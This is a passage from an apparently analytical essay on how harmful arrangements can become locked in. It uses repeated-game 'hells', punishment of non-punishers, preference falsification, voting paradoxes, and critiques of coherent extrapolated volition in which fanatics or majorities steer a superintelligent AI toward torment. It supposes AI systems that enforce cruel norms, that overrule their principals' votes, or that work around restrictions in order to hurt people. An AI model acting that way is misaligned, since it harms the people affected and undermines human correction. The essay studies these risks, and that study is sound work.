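| Choose 30 in a punishment round | 99.3 | 100 |

The discount factor, δ, is how much a prisoner cares about the next round compared with this one. In a normal round, disobeying lowers the temperature by 0.69 degrees now but raises it by 1 degree in the next round, so the prisoner gains only if δ is below 0.69. In a punishment round, the immediate drop is 0.7 degrees and the later rise is again 1 degree, so the threshold is 0.7. The rule therefore holds for any δ of at least 0.7. Since the next round is only ten seconds away, almost anyone who expected the game to continue would be patient enough.

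Oddly, the prisoners punish somebody for doing them a favour. Even those who aren't angry with the person who cooled the prison turn up the dial, because the others are about to do the same and holding back would only bring another round at 100.

The rule would fail if everyone knew which round was the last. Nobody could punish disobedience after that round, so everyone would choose 30. That would make the threat of punishment empty in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An institution that might last forever has no known last round. In the race between North and South, a chance of meeting again helped sustain cooperation, but the folk theorem shows that repetition can also sustain terrible arrangements.

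The minmax value limits how badly a stable rule can treat the players, meaning the people who have to follow it. Digital workers with no choices to make aren't players, so the theorem sets no limit on how much a rule can make them suffer. If citizens would punish one another for sparing the workers, they could keep up a rule that made the workers suffer enormously but was only a nuisance to the citizens.

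### How the prisoners could escape

The folk theorem identifies arrangements that could last, but it doesn't explain why a hundred people would settle on 99. In the dial game, the lasting arrangements also include a pleasant one in which everyone always chooses 30, so something in the prison's history would have to explain the bad one. Perhaps the prison was once freezing and high settings kept people alive, but when the weather improved, the rule forbade anyone to discuss changing it. Or perhaps a sadistic governor imposed the rule and then died.

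Even then, two friends could break it. If both choose 30 and never give in, the temperature is 98.6 degrees when the other 98 prisoners punish them for ever:

$$\frac{98 \times 100 + 2 \times 30}{100} = 98.6$$

That is cooler than the normal 99. A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains for one person acting alone, so two people who trust each other may still gain by acting together.

*Milder temperature makes a hell stable* points out that one stubborn prisoner may be enough to end the hell. Suppose somebody chooses 30 in every round. The rule then requires 100 forever, so the punishment can't get any worse, and a second prisoner can lower the temperature by choosing 30 at no extra risk. The same is true for everyone else, and the temperature falls to 30. The stubborn prisoner endures an extra 0.3 degrees a round until the others realize this, which is little compared with the benefit of ending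 the hell.

A less extreme rule is harder to break. In the version proposed there, the normal setting is 99 − *m*, and it rises by one degree for each person who disobeyed in the last round, up to 100. With *m* at 20, the prison is normally at 79 degrees. If 20 stubborn prisoners always choose 30, the other 80 are supposed to choose 99, and the temperature rises to 85.2. A patient prisoner still has a reason to obey, because one more act of disobedience would raise the others' setting to 100. The punishment runs out only with a 21st stubborn prisoner, when the setting is already at 100 and can't rise further. The rule works up to an *m* of about 30. Beyond that, too few obedient prisoners remain for a one-degree rise in their settings to outweigh what a person gains by disobeying.

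So the worst rule is fragile in this game, because there is almost nothing worse to threaten rule-breakers with. That is mildly reassuring about hells in which the rule-followers are also the victims, but less so about rules that mainly hurt others, because the rule-followers then have plenty left to lose.

The dial game also makes rebellion unusually easy because the punishment falls equally on everybody, whereas in Alexander's country it falls on the rebels. Two friends who agreed to stop taking the shocks would both be killed, so a rebellion would need enough people to fight off the rest.

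### Punishing people who won't punish

Biologists and anthropologists reached a similar conclusion by asking which behaviours can survive in a population. Boyd and Richerson (1992) give the answer in their title, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. The most troubling strategy they describe, which they call moralistic, is to follow a norm and punish anyone who breaks it or fails to punish those who do.

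A simplified version shows why the norm can be almost anything. Let following it cost *c*, let taking part in a punishment cost *k*, and let receiving a punishment cost *p*. If everybody else is moralistic, a person who breaks the norm saves *c* and loses *p*, and a person who refuses to punish saves *k* and loses *p*. Neither choice pays if

$$p > c \quad \text{and} \quad p > k$$

Whether the behaviour helps or harms the group appears nowhere in these conditions.

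The usual objection is that punishing people takes effort. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note that punishers provide a public good, so they can be exploited by people who follow the norm but leave the punishing to others. Punishing these shirkers only moves the problem up a level, because someone then has to punish those who don't punish the shirkers, and so on without end. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* questions whether real people punish non-punishers at all.

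One partial reply comes from *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003). The burden of following a norm is the same however many people follow it, but the burden of punishing shrinks as offenders become rare. A norm that nearly everyone obeys therefore takes little effort to enforce, and people who leave the punishing to others gain very little. A second partial reply is that people seem to have some taste for punishment. According to the review *Punishment*, people in laboratory games willingly pay to punish even when nobody is watching and they will never meet the offender again.

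*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people would enforce a harmful norm. Players in groups of four could keep their money or put some into a common pot. In the harmful version, each unit in the pot paid 0.2 units to every member of the group. For each unit, the contributor lost 0.8 and the other three gained 0.6 between them, so every contribution left the group poorer. Players could pay to fine one another in only some of the groups.

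Players contributed an average of 0.7 units a round without fines and 3.4 with them. In a neutral version, where contributions neither helped nor harmed the group as a whole, the averages were 1.6 and 5.6. Of the 116 players who could punish, 83 did so at least once. Players who contributed less than their partners received over three times as much punishment as those who contributed more. In the harmful version, the extra contributions left players in games with fines an average of 10.8 units poorer over the whole game than players in games without them, before counting what they spent on fining people.

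In a second experiment, new participants read the rules and rated how appropriate each contribution was. They earned money for matching the most common answer, so they had to guess what other people thought. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, although it was the best choice for the group. Among participants who saw a record of a real game with fines, those who saw more punishment more strongly condemned contributing nothing.

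This is good evidence that people will enforce a norm that makes their group worse off. It differs from the electric shocks, though, because contributing helped the other three players and so looked generous. Players may have carried over a habit from situations where generosity is worthwhile. The experiment also doesn't show that anybody disliked the norm, because the second part measured what people believed about others' opinions, not their own opinions.

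Neighbouring groups have historically been another check on bad norms. A group with a ruinous rule may lose out to its neighbours, or notice that they are doing better and copy them. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes how theorists turned to this selection between groups to explain why helpful norms should win out over all the others that punishment could stabilise, but considers this premature. If selection between groups does matter, a world government would weaken it because there would be no neighbours left to copy or lose to.

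### Hidden opinions

Alexander's citizens all know that everyone hates the shocks, but in real societies, people who dislike a rule may think they are nearly alone. One cause is what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, in which social pressure leads people to publicly state preferences they don't hold. Each person who does this makes the rule look more popular, which puts more pressure on everyone else.

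Kuran illustrates the effect in *Now Out of Never* (1991), his paper on the fall of communism in eastern Europe. Imagine ten citizens, each of whom will oppose the government openly once a certain percentage of the population already does so. Their thresholds are

$$0,\ 20,\ 20,\ 30,\ 40,\ 50,\ 60,\ 70,\ 80,\ 100$$

The first citizen protests whatever happens, which puts 10 per cent in open opposition. Nobody else will join at that level, so the government looks secure. Now suppose a bad day at work lowers the second citizen's threshold from 20 to 10. That citizen joins, and 20 per cent is enough to bring in the third, who brings in the fourth, and so on until 90 per cent are in open opposition. The two societies differed only in one citizen's threshold, which nobody could have detected beforehand by watching how people behaved.

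Kuran cites a survey, taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, that asked East Germans whether they had expected such a revolution a year earlier. Five per cent said yes, and 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise. People may misremember or exaggerate their surprise, but few experts had predicted the revolution either. A regime that depends on people hiding their opinions can therefore be much weaker than it looks, though it can also last for decades, as East Germany's did.

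A small number of zealots can start such a norm. Damon Centola, Robb Willer and Michael Macy modelled this in *The Emperor's Dilemma* (2005). Their simulated people mostly opposed a norm but could give in to pressure, and those who gave in could start pressuring others. A few zealots failed to spread the norm when everyone could see everyone else, but when people saw only their neighbours, it could take hold in one place and then spread.

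A simpler example shows why. Suppose people give in and start pressing others once a quarter of the people they can see are pressing them. On a grid of 1,000 people with eight neighbours each, two zealots living side by side are enough to make everyone enforce a norm that only the two of them believe in. The four people who border both zealots give in first, then press their own neighbours, and the pressure spreads across the grid. But if each person could see all 1,000 people, the two zealots would be only 0.2 per cent of the crowd and nobody would give in. In the original model, a few links between distant people also made these cascades less likely, presumably because they let people see that the norm was not universal.

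Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Macy argue in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009) that people enforce rules they disagree with so that their own obedience looks sincere. In one of their experiments, participants tasted wine samples from the same bottle, one of which the researchers had spoiled with vinegar. The participants saw ratings, supposedly from other tasters, that praised the spoiled sample, and many went along with them. One further taster rated the wines honestly. Participants who had conformed criticised the honest taster when they had to judge the others' tasting ability in public, but were kinder to him when their judgement was private.

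A second experiment found the same pattern with an unintelligible academic text. In a third, observers took people who enforced a norm to be genuine supporters of it, so enforcing a norm can hide private doubts about it. This helps explain who punishes the shirkers, because people who fear looking insincere have their own reason to punish. Insulting someone's palate is far less serious than killing a neighbour, but a mild version of the mechanism in Alexander's country seems to exist.

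Correcting people's beliefs about what others think can loosen a norm. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott showed this in *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), an experiment with 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The men came in groups of about 30, often from the same social circles. Each man said privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and guessed how many others in the room would say yes. Some 87 per cent said yes, but about three-quarters underestimated how many others did.

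The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Among the men who were told the figure, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Three to five months later, about 16 per cent of wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent in the other group. About 6 per cent had been interviewed for one, compared with about 1 per cent in the other group, but the study found no clear effect on employment.

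Telling the men one number, once, changed what some families did months later. But most of the men still took the gift card, so mistaken beliefs were far from the only obstacle. The experiment took place while the government was encouraging women to work, and none of the men risked death by signing up.

Accurate information about people's opinions can also do harm. Suppose most voters privately don't care about digital workers but pretend to care because they think everyone else does. Publishing their real opinions would remove the social pressure that protects the workers. This remedy helps only if people are privately kinder than they appear.

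### What an obedient AI changes

Human enforcement is patchy. Let *q* be the chance that someone who breaks a rule gets caught. Obeying is then worthwhile if

$$qp > c$$

If following a rule makes someone 1 point worse off and enforcers catch 5 per cent of offenders, the punishment must be worse than 20 points to deter them. If an AI watches everyone and catches 99 per cent, a punishment of just over 1 point is enough. A rule could then last without extreme cruelty towards the people who follow it, and they would have less reason to rebel.

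An AI would also remove the endless chain of punishers, because it doesn't mind the work and nobody would have to punish it for shirking. It has no private sympathy for offenders, and it could make fewer mistakes. *The cost of noise* describes an experiment in which unreliable punishment failed to sustain cooperation. Players punished serious free riders less often and spent more on punishing people who had contributed more than the punisher, an average of 0.93 units, up from 0.42. Such mistakes would presumably make a harmful norm harder to sustain too, and accurate machines would remove that obstacle.

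An AI that does what people intend could still help enforce the shocks in Alexander's example if the citizens instruct it by public vote. Each citizen votes to keep the rules, and fully intends to, because the alternative is death. A defender of alignment might say that the AI would see that the citizens hate the shocks and refuse to help. But it would then be overruling their vote based on a guess about their private feelings, which is riskier than obeying. Most of us would be glad if it did so in this case, but in others people would have good reason to fear a machine that ignored their votes whenever it thought it knew better.

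The simplest remedy is to make the vote secret. Suppose each citizen gains 10 points if the rules are repealed, and anyone who publicly votes for a repeal that fails loses 50 points as punishment. A fairly optimistic citizen might think repeal has an 80 per cent chance of passing and that one vote will almost certainly make no difference. Voting for repeal in public gives that citizen a one-in-five chance of losing 50 points, an average loss of 10, and almost no gain. If everyone reasons this way, no one votes for repeal. A secret ballot removes the threat of punishment, so even a tiny chance of casting the deciding vote is reason enough to vote for repeal.

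There is evidence that secrecy changes votes. In *Land and Power* (2008), Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson studied Chile's introduction of an effective secret ballot in 1958. Before the reform, right-wing parties linked to landlords did much better where many voters depended on landlords for work and housing. Afterwards, the difference disappeared.

Polling can protect people in a similar way. In one variant of a method that the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, each person secretly tosses a coin before answering whether they oppose the rule. Those who get heads say yes regardless, and those who get tails tell the truth. If a share *x* say yes, the true share of opponents is

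$$2x - 1$$

so 95 per cent saying yes would mean that 90 per cent are opposed. A "yes" might only mean that the coin came up heads. The weakness is that "no" still proves loyalty, so frightened people may say it whatever the coin shows, and the poll will then understate the opposition.

An AI could run such votes and polls cheaply and publish only the totals. But an AI that does what its controllers intend will reveal who voted for repeal if they order it to, so the system must be unable to reveal the names, and frightened voters have to believe that. A very capable AI might also work out people's opinions from their shopping, messages or faces. People who falsify their preferences can at least keep their real views to themselves. If a regime could detect those views, it could punish disloyalty before anyone acted on it.

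Even when people know that they all dislike a rule, they still have to abandon it together. Gerry Mackie's *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) describes how Chinese reformers achieved this with footbinding. Parents bound their daughters' feet partly because they expected that no one would marry a girl with natural feet, so no family could safely stop alone. Reformers organised associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet, which ensured that the daughters would have men to marry. In one rural district south of Beijing, the practice fell from 99 per cent of girls in 1889 to almost none by 1919, after surviving in China for about a thousand years. Education campaigns and a changing economy also helped, but the speed of the collapse is easier to explain if families felt trapped in the practice than if they cherished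 it.

An AI could organise pledges like these even where joining openly would be dangerous. Each citizen of Alexander's country could secretly promise to stop taking the shocks once, say, 80 per cent had promised the same. The AI would say nothing until it had enough names, then tell everyone at once. Nobody would have to go first, and the remaining 20 per cent would probably be too few to kill the rest, which many of them would no longer want to do anyway.

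This works only while people enforce the rules. If machines do the killing and 80 per cent of the citizens stop together, the machines will kill them all. Even unanimous agreement is useless if the machines will not accept a new order, or will accept one only from somebody who proposes it aloud, which breaks the second rule. It would be safer to build a way out into the enforcement, for example by having every rule lapse unless a majority renews it by secret ballot each year. Alexander's country would then abolish the shocks at the first vote, although secret votes can go wrong for reasons other than fear. Somebody would still have to propose the clause before the machines took over enforcement, while it was safe to propose things.

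## Democratic control: how votes and combined wishes can go wrong

A secret ballot frees the citizens of Alexander's country because they all want the same thing and only fear stops them from voting for it. In most electorates people want different things, so they can vote freely and honestly and still end up with a future that most of them reject.

"Most people would reject it" can mean different things, though:

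- A majority prefers a particular alternative.
- A majority opposes each part of the outcome.
- Most people would reject the outcome if they knew more and thought about it for longer.

An outcome can pass one of these tests and fail another. Most people might oppose a new tax but still prefer it to any other way of paying for a hospital. Voters might be content with their digital workers for a century and then learn that the workers had been in agony all along. During that century no majority wanted an alternative, even though most people would have rejected the arrangement on reflection.

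### Winning an election while losing every issue

Ostrogorski's paradox shows how a majority can vote for a platform even though a majority opposes each policy in it. The economist J. S. Kelly gives an example with five voters and three issues. Suppose the issues concern the settlement of space. The Expansion Party wants to use digital workers who suffer, go without inspections, and adopt a charter that nobody can amend. The Restraint Party opposes all three. Each voter chooses the party they agree with on more issues.

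| Voter | Suffering workers | No inspections | Permanent charter | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | for | for | against | Expansion |
| 2 | for | against | for | Expansion |
| 3 | against | for | for | Expansion |
| 4 | against | against | against | Restraint |
| 5 | against | against | against | Restraint |
| **Result** | **against, 3–2** | **against, 3–2** | **against, 3–2** | **Expansion, 3–2** |

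Each supporter of the Expansion Party dislikes one of its three policies but accepts it to get the other two, and the disliked policy varies among supporters.

Suppose that a parliament of these five people can amend the winning platform one policy at a time. They vote 3–2 to drop the suffering workers, then 3–2 to bring back inspections, then 3–2 to make the charter amendable. That leaves them with the Restraint Party's platform, which loses 3–2 to the Expansion Party's. This is a majority cycle, in which a majority approves every step but the group ends up back where it started. *Voting paradoxes and referenda* gives the simplest form, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

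In a cycle, every option would lose a majority vote to some other option, so it is a weak criticism of any outcome that a majority would have preferred something else. The result depends on when the voting stops. This matters less in an ordinary parliament, because members can reopen the question next year. If the winning platform includes a permanent charter, voting ends after the first vote, and the suffering workers stay even though one more vote would have removed them.

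The full paradox, in which the winning party is in the minority on every issue, is rare. *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* calculates that with three issues and a large electorate its probability never reaches 2 per cent, and that with four issues it is almost zero. It can't happen with two. But one terrible policy is enough to create an s-risk, and a party can easily win with one unpopular policy if voters care more about the rest of its platform.

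Some evidence suggests that moral issues suffer most from this. *Issue-bundling* reports a US survey experiment that kept the candidates' platforms fixed and varied how many candidates people could choose from. With four candidates instead of two, people's votes matched their views more closely on both economic and moral questions, but the improvement was far greater on moral ones. In a two-party election, the vote of someone who dislikes digital suffering and wants lower taxes may therefore reflect only their view on taxes. The choices were hypothetical, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a real election.

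When people vote on each issue separately, the winning combination may be one that no voter chose, as Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker show. For example, three voters might be considering three safeguards for digital workers: inspections, a right to stop working, and a power to recall the settlers. Any one of them would prevent the suffering, but each slows growth, so every voter wants exactly one. Each voter has a different favourite but would prefer any of the safeguards to none. They each vote for their favourite and against the other two, so all three safeguards lose 2–1 and the workers have no protection.

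### The order of the votes

Whoever sets the agenda can influence which option wins, as well as decide when to stop voting. Fishburn (1974), in *Paradoxes of voting*, points out that an option can win a series of pairwise majority votes even when every voter prefers the same alternative to it.

Suppose three voters are choosing between four charters. Charter P gives digital workers rights, charter Q is the same without the rights, and R and S are quite different. The voters rank them like this:

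| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1** | R | P | Q | S |
| **Voter 2** | P | Q | S | R |
| **Voter 3** | S | R | P | Q |

The chair puts P against R, and R wins 2–1. Then S beats R 2–1, and Q beats S 2–1. The voters adopt Q, the charter without rights, although all three prefer P to Q.

This could happen by accident, or because the chair wanted Q and knew the rankings. It depends on voters treating each vote separately, without looking ahead. If all three looked ahead, voter 3 would see that choosing S over R in the second vote would only lead to Q winning, and would vote for R instead, so R would become the charter. Capable AI advisers could do this kind of reasoning for everyone, so AI might largely fix this fault in voting. A last vote between Q and P would also fix it, if the chair allowed one before the charter took effect.

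### Voting to express a feeling

So far the voters have all tried to get the result they wanted. In a large election they have little reason to try very hard. If a voter has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the result, and would lose $1 million if a measure passed, the average loss from voting for it is

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} \times \$1{,}000{,}000 = \$0.10$$

A voter who gets more than ten cents' worth of satisfaction from supporting the measure may therefore support it. The satisfaction might come from punishing a group the voter hates, or from voting the way people like them vote. This is called expressive voting, and it works like a prisoner's dilemma with millions of players. If everyone does it, the measure passes and everyone loses $1 million in exchange for satisfaction worth a few dollars at most.

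Expressive voting can also favour kindness. In *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009) argue that options voters consider morally superior are more likely to win in large elections than in small ones. Suppose each voter would earn $10 if a measure to use suffering workers passed, but would get 50 cents' worth of satisfaction from voting against it. On a committee of five, if the other four were equally likely to vote either way, each member would have a 37.5 per cent chance of deciding the result. Voting against the measure would lose that member $3.75 on average, so the members vote for it. Among a million such voters, the chance is about 0.08 per cent and the average loss is less than a cent, so they vote against it.

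Turnout strengthens the effect. If voting takes 30 cents' worth of trouble, people who get 50 cents' worth of moral satisfaction from it still vote, while people who care only about the money stay home.

Feddersen and his co-authors tested the theory in the laboratory and say the results were consistent with it. In an earlier draft, Feddersen and colleagues say that the moral option may win even when most eligible voters would prefer another, because a vote in a large election is almost a hypothetical choice. That is encouraging for digital workers if voters regard sparing them as the moral option, but much less so if voters feel righteous about punishing someone. We also can't infer from the experiments how people would vote on a question as strange as the permanent treatment of digital minds.

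The result of the ten-cent calculation is much larger for a voter who cares even slightly about other people. Suppose the measure would make ten million other people lose $1 million each, and the voter minds a stranger's loss 1 per cent as much as a personal one. The average loss from voting for it is then $10,000, because the number of people affected makes up for the small chance of casting the deciding vote. A mildly altruistic voter who did this calculation would take great care, and more so if the vote concerned $10^{17}$ minds, but it is unclear how many voters do it.

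### Coherent extrapolated volition

Since ballots are a poor guide to what people want, an AI might do better to ignore them and work out people's wishes itself. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for how a superintelligent AI could do this. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would do what existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it could and consider all the arguments, and understood and controlled themselves better. It would act only to the extent that most of these improved humans agreed.

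If a friend asks for orange juice but the fridge has only lemonade, you bring them lemonade, because they would presumably want it if they knew. CEV applies the same idea to everything. Where people's improved wishes conflict, as they might about pizza toppings, the AI is supposed to leave the matter alone.

CEV is meant to avoid outcomes that people would reject on reflection, which makes it appealing when values are about to lock in. Yudkowsky asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had needed to program a superintelligence. We might all be dying gloriously in battle if they had told it to pursue their own ideals, but people might have been able to move beyond those ideals if it had been told to do what the Greeks would want after learning and thinking more.

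However, the AI needs a rule for combining the wishes of people who still disagree, and most of the problems come from this rule. People may also disagree about which rule to use.

### A mildly hostile majority

Thomas Cederborg has written a series of essays on what could go wrong if people successfully built such an AI. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), he starts with majority voting. Voting theorists often require voting rules to meet the Condorcet criterion, the intuitive condition that an option should win if it would beat every other option in a head-to-head vote.

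Suppose that 51 per cent of people agree about everything and would mildly prefer, all else equal, that the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. That option beats every other option 51–49, so an AI that obeys the Condorcet criterion must choose it, no matter how weak the majority's preference is or how strongly the minority objects.

Real democracies sometimes persecute minorities, but Cederborg points out that no elected government can suddenly oppress half the country without difficulty or risk. A majority with only a slight wish to oppress the other half won't start a civil war to do it. A sufficiently powerful AI would remove the risk of war and the need for soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part, so the same voters, feeling no more strongly, could choose oppression they would never have chosen before.

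Whether a majority holds such hostile preferences is an empirical question, but the example also works if the majority wants something other than cruelty. If enslaving the rest would make each of the 51 per cent slightly richer, the rule leads to the same result.

One might instead measure how strongly people feel and add up the scores. This also depends on the details. Cederborg considers a method that rescales everyone's scores to have the same variance, a standard measure of how spread out they are. Imagine a man called Bob who wants exactly one of *n* possible outcomes and considers all the others equally worthless. An ordinary person likes half of the outcomes and dislikes the other half. After the rescaling, the gap between a good and a bad outcome is 2 points for the ordinary person, but for Bob it is

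$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{n-1}} \approx \sqrt{n}$$

With $10^{22}$ possible outcomes, Bob outvotes 50 billion ordinary people. An AI choosing among all the ways to arrange the future would have far more than $10^{22}$ options.

Giving everyone the same gap between their best and worst outcomes easily solves the problem of Bob, because he then counts as one person. It also protects the 49 per cent. If each member of the majority would gain 1 per cent of that gap from the persecution and each victim would lose 99 per cent, then for every hundred people the gains add up to 0.51 gaps and the losses to 48.51. But small gains to enough people can still outweigh huge losses to a few. Eight billion people who each gained 1 per cent could outweigh the complete ruin of almost 80 million others.

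### One fanatic in a million

The version of CEV that Cederborg worries about most, Parliamentarian CEV, was supposed to protect minorities. It borrows from Nick Bostrom, who suggested that people unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament where delegates for each theory bargain with one another. In Parliamentarian CEV, the delegates represent individual people instead. They must negotiate as if one randomly chosen vote would decide everything, and then they vote on what the AI should do.

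The imaginary lottery means that a narrow majority can't be sure of winning. If talks break down, a 49 per cent minority has a 49 per cent chance of getting its way, so a majority with only a weak desire to hurt that minority will quickly give up the idea.

But the lottery also gives power to anyone who would do something dreadful if they won. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Cederborg imagines a tiny group of fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment possible. The other delegates might vote for a lesser punishment that the fanatics would accept, to avoid even a small chance of the worst one.

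To see how much they would concede, let a share ε of the population be fanatics. Call the best outcome for everyone else Heaven and give it a value of 1. An empty universe is worth 0, and the fanatics' Hell is worth −*H*. If there is no deal, the other delegates expect Heaven with probability 1 − ε and Hell with probability ε. Compared with a certain Heaven, the most they would give up to avoid the lottery is therefore

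$$1 - [(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon H] = \varepsilon(1+H)$$

A selfish group of the same size, which would take everything and leave the others with nothing, could extract at most ε. A group that wants to hurt people has 1 + *H* times as much bargaining power.

With one fanatic per million people, or about 8,000 in the world today, the formula gives these results:

| How many times worse Hell is than Heaven is good (*H*) | The most the others would concede | What they would accept instead of the lottery |
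|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | Almost all of Heaven |
| 999,999 | 1 | An empty universe |
| 10 million | 10 | A future nine times as bad as Heaven is good |

In the last row, the others' delegates would vote for a certain future worth −8, since they expect about −9 from the lottery.

These are upper limits, and what the fanatics get depends on how easily they are satisfied. If a mild punishment would please them nearly as much as Hell, good negotiators could get them to settle for that. If they want the exact opposite of what everyone else wants, they will refuse anything less harmful than the limit. The rule therefore gives most to the people whose hatred is hardest to satisfy. South would drop its threats against North if it knew that North would never give in, but the fanatics want the punishment for its own sake, so refusing to bargain with them doesn't remove their reason for asking.

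This is especially perverse because nobody ever holds the lottery. The delegates only have to bargain as if they were going to hold one. In a straightforward vote, Heaven would beat Hell by 999,999 to 1.

The argument depends on how bad Hell could be. In Cederborg's example, even the lesser punishment involves creating $10^{15}$ minds for each heretic, making the heretic care about them as much as possible, and torturing them for $10^{15}$ subjective years. He is confident that a superintelligent AI could think of something far worse, so the delegates would settle for this one. One could object that past a certain point, people can't find one horror a million times worse than another. If so, *H* has an upper limit, and a very small group of fanatics has little power.

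That would prevent the worst results but not every s-risk. With *H* at only 100, the delegates would concede about 0.01 per cent of Heaven's value, enough to let the fanatics torment one person in a million. In a population of $10^{20}$, that would be $10^{14}$ people, about a thousand for every human who has ever lived.

In a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023, Yudkowsky says that Cederborg is right. He gives an example in which 1 per cent of people want Hell for everyone else and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. By the formula above, the others would concede 1.01, slightly more than the whole of Heaven. He agrees that this is more than enough reason not to start negotiations from such a lottery, and adds that anyone who can't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to build CEV.

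The parliamentary version dates from 2016, so the flaw stood for about seven years in a prominent proposal meant to be fair to everybody. That seems more worrying than the fanatics themselves. The flaw was easy to see once someone had pointed it out, but if an AI had been built with it in the meantime, people might have had no chance to fix it.

### Possible remedies

Removing the imaginary lottery would take away the fanatics' power. But if ordinary majority voting replaced it, the 51 per cent could again do whatever they liked to the rest.

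Another idea is to keep the lottery but allow only Pareto improvements, meaning changes that make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. This rules out hell, which is clearly worse for the heretics. But Cederborg argues that it rules out everything else too, because whatever a powerful AI does, even if it does nothing, someone among billions of people will be worse off by their own standards. A fanatic may consider any world with unpunished heretics worse than the present one, and then the AI can't even cure a heretic's cancer. We could avoid this by counting only how each person's own life goes and ignoring their opinions about other people's lives. Then there might be plenty of Pareto improvements, especially if AI made everyone richer. But this works by excluding the fanatics' hostile wishes, and it would be simpler to exclude those wishes directly.

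Yudkowsky suggests a way to do that. The AI would first work out the combined wishes of everyone on Earth. It would then use the improved wishes of the project's contributors to approve or reject the result, but not to edit it. If the result was rejected, the AI would start again, leaving out those parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. It would check the new result in the same way and shut down safely if that was rejected too. Anyone who complained about the exclusion would have to explain why they should be free to disregard others while being protected from the same treatment.

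It's a neat answer to the fanatics, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has. CEV was supposed to be something people could agree on before they knew the result, and a rival government may not agree to a plan that gives an American company's staff that veto. Somebody also has to define which wishes show a lack of concern. A definition that is too narrow lets subtler hostility through, while a broad one could exclude people for harsh views about criminal justice.

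Constitutional rights are a more familiar remedy, since many countries have experience with them. A charter could forbid the AI to torture anyone, whatever the vote, which would settle the case of the 51 per cent. Unlike the other remedies, it doesn't require knowing what people think or feel.

It is hard to choose the rights and decide who can change them. If amending the charter takes two-thirds of voters, any minority of more than a third can block the removal of its rights, but it can also keep a terrible clause in place forever. Making rights harder to remove also makes mistakes harder to correct, and the ancient Greeks would have included slavery in a bill of rights. Cederborg worries instead that an AI that wanted to hurt somebody would be good at finding ways around any restriction, so he would rather prevent it from wanting to hurt anyone.

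His own suggestion is to give each person a say over the preferences that refer to them. In the version he sketches in his 2023 essay, the AI considers a preference about a man called Steve only if the preference shows concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approves of it. The AI then ignores the fanatics' wish to punish Steve. Because they can no longer bargain with that wish, the other delegates have no reason to offer them a lesser punishment for Steve.

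Cederborg thinks this is incompatible with an AI that does what a group wants. His example is Dave, who cracks his knuckles and wants to remain someone who enjoys it. Everyone else wants the AI to change him, everyone feels equally strongly about it, and nobody has any opinion about personal autonomy. An AI that serves the group would change Dave, but one that gives him a say would leave him alone. The conflict is real in this case, but it matters less in practice because most people do have opinions about autonomy, and most of us would still call a country democratic after it adopts a bill of rights.

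There are harder problems with the rule itself:

- A murderer would not approve of other people's wish to lock him up, so the rule needs an exception for punishment, which is just what the fanatics want.
- An inquisitor may sincerely believe that pain will save Steve's soul. His preference then shows concern for Steve's well-being, at least as he sees it.
- It isn't obvious which preferences are about Steve. Almost any decision about the air, the law or his children affects him.
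- The fanatics could ask for new minds to torment. The wish isn't about anyone who already has a say, so nobody could refuse.

Cederborg claims that an AI without something like the rule would be unsafe, but not that the rule is enough to make an AI safe. Even the first claim may be too strong, since a good list of rights might protect Steve just as well. A sensible designer would probably give a few rights to any mind that can suffer, refuse to count purely hostile wishes, and try hard to keep the whole design open to correction.

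A more basic objection is that nobody may ever build such an AI. A company or government that could build a superintelligence would probably prefer one that obeyed its builder. Yudkowsky says that CEV is far too difficult for a first attempt, and that the first advanced AI should probably do some limited task. Nobody has a good reason to use the parliamentary version now that its flaw is public.

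Cederborg answers that a limited AI only postpones the choice. The people who control it might later have to decide quickly what a more powerful AI should aim for, and they might pick whatever proposal sounded fairest at the time. This seems possible, although much else would have to happen before fanatics were bargaining over Hell, and the parliamentary version probably adds very little to the total risk. Majority rule is more of a danger because it is familiar. Cederborg mentions that Elon Musk once advocated an AI run by majority vote, and tired negotiators could easily think of the same thing.

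### Coordination failure or tyranny

A coordination failure hurts everyone who makes the choice, so not all of these cases are coordination failures. In a tyranny, some voters get what they want at the expense of the rest.

| Case | Which voters gain | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| All three safeguards lose | None, compared with any one safeguard | Coordination failure |
| The charter without rights wins | None, compared with the same charter with rights | Coordination failure |
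| Everyone loses $1 million after an expressive vote | None | Coordination failure |
| The Expansion Party wins | Three of the five | Neither, unless it oppresses the other two |
| An AI persecutes 49 per cent of people | The other 51 per cent | Majority tyranny |
| Delegates give in to fanatics | One person in a million | Minority tyranny |

The Expansion Party's victory is not a coordination failure, because no other platform would suit all five voters at least as well. Strictly speaking, the fanatics' victory isn't one either, because the fanatics are happy with it. But it does fit the broader idea of a result that nearly everyone rejects. The other 999,999 people in every million would have chosen a different rule if they had foreseen what this one would do.

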